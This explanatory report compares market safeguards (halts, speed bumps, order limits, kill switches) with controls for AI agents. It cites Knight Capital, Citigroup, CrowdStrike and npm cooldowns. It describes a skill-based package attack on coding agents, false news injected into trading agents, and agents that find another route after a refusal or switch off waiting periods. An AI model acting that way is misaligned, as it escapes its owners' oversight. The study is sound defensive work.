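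Both studies had to account for changes to Alpha's fees and legal status that took effect on the same day. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites both and calls the evidence on speed bumps mixed.

Later data from Alpha's owner gave some support to Chen and colleagues' explanation. In July 2023 the owner replaced the random delay with a fixed one of one millisecond, so that a large buyer's software could hold back its other orders by the same amount and all would arrive together. TSX (2023) reports that institutions' success rate in trading with the offers on Alpha rose from 75% to 87%. This suggests that the random delay had helped traders withdraw their offers, but it doesn't show that the delay had raised costs across the market.

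### Too short for anyone to read a headline

None of these delays is long enough for a person to read anything. Five seconds is too short for a human reaction, according to the RavenPack study, and it is more than 14,000 times as long as IEX's delay and 50 times as long as one of the proposed batch auctions.

US rules also make it hard for an exchange to impose a longer delay. When the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, it decided that an exchange's prices do not count as immediately available if a deliberate delay is more than minimal. SEC staff set that limit at one millisecond.

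The model behind batch auctions also assumes that the public signal always gives the share's true value, so it doesn't cover false news. If a thousand AI agents believed an invented report of an arrest, a batch auction would carry out their orders together at a single price, which would still be wrong.

Ending the races would remove the reward for being a few microseconds faster, but not the cost of spending ten minutes checking a headline.

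### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Software updates give clearer evidence of what a longer delay can do. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs in the core of the operating system on customers' computers and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update for the Windows version, and computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later.

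Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million Windows devices were affected. They were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that ran critical services. No new machines were exposed after 05:27, but some affected computers crashed each time they restarted, and people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online ten days later.

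The hazardous data came from an honest supplier, so it would have passed a check of its source. The update was configuration data, not program code, and contained patterns for the sensor to look for. The sensor was built to supply 20 values for comparison, but the new patterns required 21. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read outside the memory set aside for the data, and Windows crashed.

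CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why its tests missed the mistake. Earlier updates and the tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. The automatic check on new content assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, which made the company more confident in the fifth.

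CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor program in stages, first to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But these precautions did not cover content updates, which the company sent out quickly to respond to new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), computers that came online after 05:27 were unaffected, so a laptop that happened to be switched off overnight had, in effect, gone through a waiting period.

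After the crash, CrowdStrike adopted staged release for content updates as well. Each update now goes to a small test group, then to successively larger groups, and the company waits after each step to check reports from the machines. Customers can also decide when and where they receive updates. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed instead.

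In a small test group, a program that secretly copies passwords would be much harder to spot than a crash, which is easy to notice because the machines stop reporting.

### Malicious packages and waiting periods

Most software depends on packages, pieces of reusable code that other people publish. Developers get them from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages often depend on other packages, so a single malicious release can reach projects whose developers have never heard of the package.

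Attackers often start by stealing a package maintainer's credentials or taking over an abandoned package. They then publish a malicious new version and wait for automated tools to install it. The unauthorised version of Cline, which stayed on npm for about eight hours in February 2026, followed this pattern. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, writes that someone often identifies such an attack and the registry removes the package within a few hours.

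A waiting period, which developers usually call a cooldown, takes advantage of this. Suppose version 4.1 of a package came out two months ago and version 4.2 came out yesterday. With a seven-day waiting period, the developer's tool ignores 4.2 and installs 4.1. If the registry removes 4.2 on its second day, the project never receives it. A week's delay usually does little harm because the older version still works, whereas a trader who waited a week would miss the trade.

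William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in November 2025, examined ten past attacks. Eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026), so a seven-day wait would have avoided them. A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid the Cline release.

Ten attacks are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The sample also includes only attacks that somebody discovered. Attackers may also adapt, for example by writing code that stays harmless for the first week. A security company that reads the code might still find it, but people watching for damage would see none during that week.

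Support for waiting periods has spread quickly. In July 2025, GitHub added one to Dependabot, its tool for keeping packages up to date. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) explains that developers can set different delays for major and minor versions. ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns*, a blog post from a software security vendor, lists npm, pnpm and Yarn as package managers that also support waiting periods, and gives seven days as the typical wait.

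A delay in one tool doesn't cover the others. If Dependabot waits a week but a developer types an install command, the package manager may still fetch a version published an hour ago. Nesbitt describes a proposal for every tool to accept the same setting, so that people would have time to respond to automated attacks.

### If everyone waits

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson accepts that people detect most attacks within a few days. But he objects that those who wait to update depend on others to install the new version and discover the problem. If everyone waited a week, the discovery might happen a week later.

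How serious this is depends on who finds the malicious code. Suppose security companies would find 70 of every 100 malicious releases within a week by scanning the registries, even if nobody installed them. Users find the other 30, but only two days after people start installing them. A single project that waits a week while others don't avoids all 100. If everyone waits, they avoid the 70, but the other 30 do as much damage as they do now, a week later.

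These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be taken from Woodruff's count, which covers attacks from before waiting periods were common. Scanning finds some attacks without needing a victim. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* describes one such tool, GuardDog, which examines npm and PyPI packages before installation. However, GuardDog can detect an attack only if someone has written a rule for the signs that attack leaves. Accidental faults are harder to catch. CrowdStrike's update, for example, contained nothing malicious for a scanner to recognise, and CrowdStrike's tests had missed the error.

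Staged release deals with this objection better than a uniform wait because it deliberately updates some machines first while someone watches them. Package users could do something similar by installing new versions immediately on isolated computers that hold no passwords or customer data. It would also help if projects waited different lengths of time, since those that waited two days might discover a problem before those that waited two weeks installed the new version.

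The critic insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, goes further and doubts that delay is a real solution. Woodruff called waiting periods free, easy and highly effective, but insanitybit agrees only that they are easy. The free-rider problem is a good reason not to rely on waiting alone. But a project that waits is safer as long as others install sooner or security companies keep scanning, and at least one of these seems likely to continue.

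### Security fixes

Waiting also delays security fixes. Datadog points out that waiting periods do not protect against ordinary security flaws, such as Spring4Shell, because these are already in packages that people have used for some time. The fix usually comes as a new version, and a project that waits a week to install it stays vulnerable for that week.

Suppose a new version has a probability $q$ of being malicious, and a week's wait avoids 80% of malicious versions. Let $h$ be the probability that attackers exploit an existing flaw during that week. If both kinds of attack would do the same damage, waiting is better when

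$$0.8q > h$$

A routine update repairs no security flaw, so $h$ is zero and waiting is better. But suppose an update does repair a flaw, and attackers have a one in 1,000 chance of exploiting it during the week of waiting. If one version in 10,000 is malicious, the project should install the update at once. Attackers often learn of a flaw when its repair comes out, so $h$ may rise as the waiting period begins.

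Security fixes could be allowed to skip the wait, and GitHub lists a quick response to critical security patches among the intended benefits of Dependabot's feature. This exemption should depend on a warning from someone other than the publisher, such as a security organisation that has confirmed the flaw, because an attacker who controls a package could describe a malicious version as an urgent fix. On Alpha, traders who could avoid the delay used that ability against those who could not, and a badly designed exemption would give attackers a similar advantage.

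### Coding agents that install packages

While working on a task, an AI coding agent may install a package that no one specifically requested. A human developer might notice that a package is new or has an odd name, but the agent's owner may see only the finished program, after the package has already run.

Approving the agent's tools in advance doesn't solve this. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by researchers at the security company SafeDep. They used a skill, which is a bundle of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. The skill contained a harmless script that required a package without specifying a version. When a person reviewed the skill, the package either did not exist yet or was also harmless. The attacker could later publish a malicious version on PyPI, and the next time the agent ran the script, its software would fetch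 and run that version, even though none of the skill's own files had changed.

The reviewer could not have found the malicious code, because it did not exist at the time. The simplest protection is to name an exact version of every package in advance, which *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says would take skill authors almost no effort. A waiting period would also have helped if the tool that fetched the package enforced it on every run, but not if it applied only when the owner installed the skill, since the skill might be months old by the time the malicious version appeared.

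Coding agents could also weaken waiting periods, because an agent that can edit a project's files may be able to shorten the delay or turn it off. It might do this just to finish its task after an installation fails. A company could prevent this by making its agents get all packages from an internal copy of the registry that leaves out anything less than a week old, so that the agents have no setting to change.

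Agents may also make the first few hours of an attack more harmful. The Cline release averaged about 500 downloads an hour, and that rate would be higher if more agents installed the newest versions automatically. Most agents would lose little by waiting, because a coding task rarely needs a package released the same day.

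## Order limits, kill switches and human approval

Trading halts and waiting periods restrict many people at once, but a firm can also restrict its own systems. An order limit caps the size or number of a system's actions and is enforced outside the software that chooses them. A kill switch immediately stops an automated system and cancels its pending actions. Both can be used before anyone knows why the system is misbehaving. That would have mattered at two large trading firms, where staff spent the critical minutes looking for a cause.

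### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how a faulty software update made the router turn 212 customer orders into millions.

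The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

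When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

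From about 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight also had a limit strict enough to catch the problem early. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, which they would have passed within a second if they had grown at a steady rate. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

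The technology team then searched for the fault while the router continued to trade. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Removing a recent update is often a sensible response to a fault, but here the faulty server was the one that had not received it.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If Knight had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million in unwanted positions, roughly a ninth of the actual total, again assuming steady growth. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, but a working order limit could have acted much sooner. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in another trading group, but not for the router.

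### Citigroup, May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial markets regulator, reports that the trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 orders.

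The trader checked a field that normally showed the total value. But because a price feed was unavailable, the software used a price of -1, and the field showed -58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen gave the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader could not override, but most concerned soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of those without scrolling down. One soft block should have shown that the total was above $100 million, but it could not calculate the value because price data was missing. A final pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

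| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader created them by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | $163 billion |
| They remained available to trade until the trader cancelled them | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

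Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken Citigroup order by value, but the two pop-ups that asked for the trader's approval stopped none of it. Citigroup still sold shares worth 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each company's shares separately, with a limit of $2 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on an order's total value since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have stopped the whole order. But a $4 billion limit would still allow an order almost 70 times as large as the one the trader intended. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March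 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

Citigroup's monitoring teams did not help in time. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders. Staff on that desk saw the market fall and searched newswires for an explanation, without realising at first that Citigroup's own orders might be involved. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which supervises the safety of UK banks. That team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

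The trader found the mistake at 9:07 by looking at a separate risk system. It should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion, but it showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it held, and the amount was growing. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Some of the sales had not yet been made because the trading program was spreading them over the whole day. If it had traded as fast as Knight's router, the trader would have noticed too late.

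Neither case shows how often warnings work, because regulators do not investigate a trader who reads a pop-up and corrects the order.

### What the rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. Their controls must prevent orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. One of the SEC's main findings against Knight was that a screen showing the damage after each trade does not meet this requirement.

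The rule also requires a regular review of the controls and an annual certification by the chief executive. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was a much stronger reason to install a working limit.

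The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated person turns it on again. This shutoff would probably have stopped Power Peg early, since Knight made an average of almost 19,000 trades for each customer order.

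RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange, and monitoring systems that generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. A firm can release a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after its risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. By contrast, Citigroup's soft blocks let the trader who made the mistake dismiss the warnings without anyone else's approval.

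UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million, partly under rules that require trading systems to have suitable limits and to prevent mistaken orders. The PRA's findings show that Citigroup's controls had been weak for years. In 2018 its internal auditors tested 19 controls in the business that later made the error. Sixteen relied on manual work, and the auditors judged four to be badly designed. The PRA repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. Citigroup tested its systems individually but not how an order passed through several of them, so it could miss gaps between them.

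Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used weekend test data to quote prices once real trading began, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not check whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. Both records come from firms that regulators punished, so they aren't evidence of how well a typical firm complies.

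### A 97% approval rate

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

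A separate AI model that checks commands blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that this model missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, so careful developers might do much better. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose which of the two to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

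In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Routine actions such as reading a file go ahead without a check. For riskier ones, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. Hidden instructions in a web page therefore can't reach the checking model directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

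In an earlier test, auto mode wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up proposed changes to a program doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review of important systems.

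Frequent requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user was asked to approve a command without being told what it would do to their files. Approving a request to run a short script authorises everything in the script, even though the request may look routine.

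### When people trust the machine too much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In an experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer.

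The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies but not in four others. All four involved experts working on tasks suited to their expertise, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to care about the result. This is another reason to be cautious about Anthropic's 13.6% figure.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the US public and people at the US Military Academy and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. But each participant had given an answer before seeing advice that contradicted it. Someone who receives an approval request usually hasn't worked out an answer first, so they can more easily accept whatever the agent proposes.

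People can also miss an agent's mistakes when they try to check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed the mistake in only 28 of 71 cases, although they had done more than run the required test in 65. In 79% of the failures with a recorded confidence rating, participants rated their confidence in their solution four or five out of five.

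Many participants chose checks that could not reveal the problem. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero. In five of the 71 cases, the participant produced evidence of the mistake but did not recognise it.

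A recent failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task since the failure. The second result comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

### Requests that helped people catch errors

Better information can make human approval more useful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse.

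Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen with 20 volunteers each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
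| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final step reorganised the same facts, and its estimated effect was small enough to be due to chance.

Better-informed reviewers also refused more safe requests. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe, reviewers using the best screen would, at these rates, stop about eight of the ten and refuse about 140 safe requests. Those using the simplest screen would stop four or five and refuse about 80 safe requests. In real use, people who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably become less suspicious than these volunteers.

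Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracked where each file's contents had come from and could block an action itself. With one agent, it reduced the share of test runs that ended in an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%. The software relied on its own record of what the agent had done rather than on the agent's account.

Interrupting people with alerts can help if they have an easy way to check the agent's work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. When the screen carried a fixed safety notice, 8.6% noticed a problem, compared with 25% when alerts interrupted their work. With alerts, the rate rose from 6.3% to 40% on a cover-letter task that was simple to check, but only from 9.3% to 15% on an email task that was harder to check. Some participants who missed the attack said the alerts had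 made them feel safer.

Making an agent's work easier to check can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's work with 12 people. They found errors faster, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right.

Asking people for fewer approvals does not by itself make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these actions. Another group set rules in advance and received about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules told the assistant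 to ask first, and when it asked, they usually said yes.

For a third group, an AI model passed only ten actions to each participant for approval, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of those seven. Some may have wanted travel insurance or a lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. But if an automatic check flags an action and leaves the decision to a person, that person can still approve it.

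### When approval counts as review

A reviewer first needs enough time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. At 10.8 minutes each, a person could review about 44 pieces of work in an eight-hour day. Simple requests take much less time, but even at 33 seconds each, the time in Hossain and colleagues' best condition, 200 requests would take almost two hours. If the task can't wait that long, a person can approve the action but not review it, much as CNBC aired the tariff headline before tracing its source.

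The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the agent or the item the agent has just read. Citigroup's trader used a separate risk system to find the mistake, after a missing price feed had caused the usual check to fail. If an agent's request to sell shares only repeats the headline, the reviewer has no better evidence than the agent had. Asking an agent whether its own code is correct is also a weak check.

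People must get few enough approval requests to keep paying attention, and the requests should concern decisions that matter. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Asking someone once whether an agent may publish a program is probably more useful than asking them 50 times about the commands that lead up to it.

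The reviewer must be able to refuse, and the refusal must stop the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a user denies permission. If a person refuses one command, the agent may therefore do the same thing with another. The refusal should cover the result, such as sending the file, whichever command the agent uses. Auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the session.

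## How far market safeguards carry over to AI agents

Market safeguards apply to orders, which have a price, a size and an exchange that records them. An AI agent may also send email, delete files or pay a stranger, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo those actions. How well a safeguard carries over to agents depends on what triggers it, who can use it and what it can undo.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | Who can use it | What it can undo | Equivalent for an agent |
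|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | A large price move, or pending company news | The exchange | No completed trades, but traders can cancel waiting orders | A service refuses one type of action from every agent for a set time |
| Enforced delay | Every order or new release | The exchange, or the software's user | Nothing, but a bad action may never happen | The agent's software holds a payment or installation until the wait ends |
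| Order limit | An order above a preset size, price or number | The broker or trading firm | Nothing, but it blocks the order | A cap on payments, messages or deletions |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or an automatic alarm | The trading firm | Orders that have not yet traded | The owner removes the agent's access and cancels its pending actions |
| Cancelling mistaken trades | A price far from the market price | The exchange | Completed trades, for a short time | A service restores deleted files or recalls a payment |

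US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far from the market price. After the flash crash of 2010, they cancelled trades made more than 60% away from earlier prices. The other parties may have wanted to keep their bargains, but exchange members agree in advance to accept such decisions. The rule is based on the price of a trade, not the reason for it, so it would not cover someone who sold at an ordinary price during the White House hoax of 2013, when the market was down about 1%.

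Order limits and delays carry over best, because an agent's owner can impose them without anyone else's agreement. A company can stop its invoice agent from paying more than $500 at a time, or from paying a new supplier during its first 24 hours. The Frontier Model Forum favours placing such limits outside the agent's reasoning, where nothing the agent reads can override them.

A kill switch is harder to copy because an agent may be halfway through a task. If the owner stops a trading agent after it buys shares but before it places the automatic sell order that would limit its loss, the account holds the shares without that protection. An agent stopped while moving customer records might leave them split between two databases. The owner therefore needs a plan for finishing or reversing any interrupted task.

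Restarting is also difficult if the agent has a memory. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent reads an altered headline about Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's prospects are good. It buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. Deleting the headline on the second day would not prevent either purchase, because the agent would still hold the belief. Finding where things went wrong can also be hard. In a test Ren and colleagues cite, the best method for analyzing failed runs by a team of agents identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of them, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

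### What exchanges have and agents lack

An exchange sees every order sent to it and knows which member sent it. It also publishes a price, so everyone can see when something unusual is happening. Suppose one email misleads 1,000 AI assistants at different companies. Some forward confidential messages, some pay a false invoice and some delete files. The email provider might notice the forwarded messages and the banks might notice the payments, but only the companies could see the deletions. Nobody sees the whole pattern, and there is no public price to show that something unusual is happening.

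The nearest thing to an exchange is a service that many agents use, such as a payment network or a package registry. A registry can withdraw a malicious package for everyone at once, though it can't remove copies already installed. Companies that supply AI models could stop even more agents. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the US broker runs its own trading agents only on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a model supplier usually can't tell a mistaken sale from a sensible one, and shutting down every agent would also stop those trying to reduce their owners' risk.

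Another gap is that a website may not know whether a visitor is a person or an agent, or who owns the agent, whereas a broker knows its customers. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity management among the problems that still need research.

The biggest difference is that most services cannot reverse an action's effects on the recipient's side. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. If the recipient refuses to return such a payment, the sender has no exchange official to appeal to. Disclosure is worse, because even a cooperative recipient can't forget a confidential message on request. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, more than half of the tools that let agents change something had effects that nobody can undo.

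For actions like these, the safeguard has to work before the agent acts. An owner could let an agent write to anyone inside the company but require approval for every message to a new outside address. That restricts the agent more than a market restricts a trader, but a trader who buys shares by mistake can sell them again.

### Five defences for a trading agent

Wang and Saxena propose five ways to protect a trading agent from false reports without making it ignore all breaking news. The table shows how each would treat an invented report of a chief executive's arrest.

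| Defence | What the agent would do | Main drawback | Tested by Wang and Saxena? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims signed by their issuer | Ignore the report until an official source confirms it | The agent misses true rumours | No |
| Stronger evidence for larger actions | Make a small trade, but require confirmation for a large one | The agent gains less from true early news | No |
| Agreement between independent sources | Wait for a source that did not copy the first | The news loses value during the wait | No |
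| Smaller actions under doubt | Trade less when it has little confidence in the source | Someone has to measure confidence reliably | No |
| Aggregation | Act on a summary of several analysts' views | Each decision takes longer and costs more | Yes |

Aggregation cut the share of changed decisions to 9%, but all the analysts read the same feed, so this did not test aggregation across independent sources.

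To count as signed, a claim would need something like the identification number of an official company filing. A signature from whoever wrote a social media post would not qualify. Wang and Saxena think this defence needs infrastructure that nobody has yet.

An attacker can post the same claim in several places, so counting sources is not enough. Wang and Saxena also tried single items in which several sources were said to agree, and these succeeded in 62% of runs. An agent needs to establish that two outlets obtained the story separately, which is often hard even for a person. Reuters, for example, had taken the tariff rumour from CNBC. In an earlier review of 15 academic designs for trading agents, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a story came from and checked it against other outlets.

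The success of trading less under doubt depends on who estimates the doubt. Ren and colleagues warn that the confidence agents express is a poor guide to how often they are right. A forger can also raise an agent's confidence by naming a source and sounding urgent. The estimate would be harder to manipulate if it were based on the outlet's record of past errors, although a false report from a reliable outlet's hacked account would still benefit from that record.

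Wang and Saxena expect people to start by requiring stronger evidence for larger actions and taking smaller actions when in doubt. These two defences need only one extra check and a change to how the agent records its decisions. Wang and Saxena have also designed a defence that combines several of these ideas. It flags suspicious wording, scores each item against other sources and the agent's own market data, and limits the trade according to the score. They have not yet reported how well it works.

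They want anyone who tests a defence to report its false-positive rate as well as the attack success rate, since an agent that ignores all news is easy to protect. But their success rate is a poor measure of how well a limit on trade size works, because it counts any change of action. In 95% of the successful attacks, the action changed, not just the number of shares. An agent that bought $2,000 of shares instead of $16,000 would still count as misled. A size limit could prevent most of the damage while the success rate stayed at 62%, so a fair test would also measure how much money the agent moved.

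### What a 10% cap would do

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, false good news led the agent to put about $16,000 of its available $20,000 into a stock. If the owner had capped purchases based on unconfirmed news at 10% of the available money, the agent could have spent only $2,000. If 1,000 identical agents read the same item, the cap would cut their combined purchases from about $16 million to at most $2 million.

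This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the software can tell which purchases rely on unconfirmed news and that the attacker doesn't adapt. If the cap applies to each news item separately, eight false items could bring the total back to $16,000. The cap should therefore cover the agent's total holdings based on unconfirmed news, including shares it bought on earlier days.

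The cap also costs the owner money when the news is true. Suppose a true report raises a share's price by 5%, and confirmation arrives halfway through the rise. An uncapped agent invests $16,000 at once and gains $800. A capped agent invests $2,000 at once and the other $14,000 after confirmation, and gains about $440. If the report is false and the shares lose 5%, the uncapped agent loses $800 and the capped agent loses $100.

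If 90% of such reports are true, the average gain is $640 without the cap and about $386 with it. The cap leaves this owner better off only when fewer than about 66% of reports are true. An owner who thinks mainly about ordinary news therefore has a financial reason to remove the cap.

Other investors may still benefit from the cap. Wang and Saxena expect the effect on prices to grow faster than the number of agents when their orders arrive within a few seconds of each other. Cutting each order by seven-eighths could then reduce the price movement by more than seven-eighths. An owner who sets the cap has little reason to consider the benefit to others, but a broker or regulator might.

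Size is also often a poor measure of harm outside trading. It makes sense to require better evidence for larger payments from an invoice agent, because a $5,000 mistake is worse than a $50 one. But even a short email can leak a password, so the evidence required of an email agent should depend on what the message contains and who will receive it.

### Pausing many agents at once

In a 2025 paper on virtual agent economies, researchers at Google DeepMind considered how to organise economies in which AI agents trade with one another. They distinguished designed economies from those that emerge on their own, and asked how easily trouble could spread from the agents' economy to the human one. They thought current trends were leading to a large, unplanned agent economy closely connected to the human one. Their suggestions included auctions to allocate resources and systems to establish trust and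 accountability.

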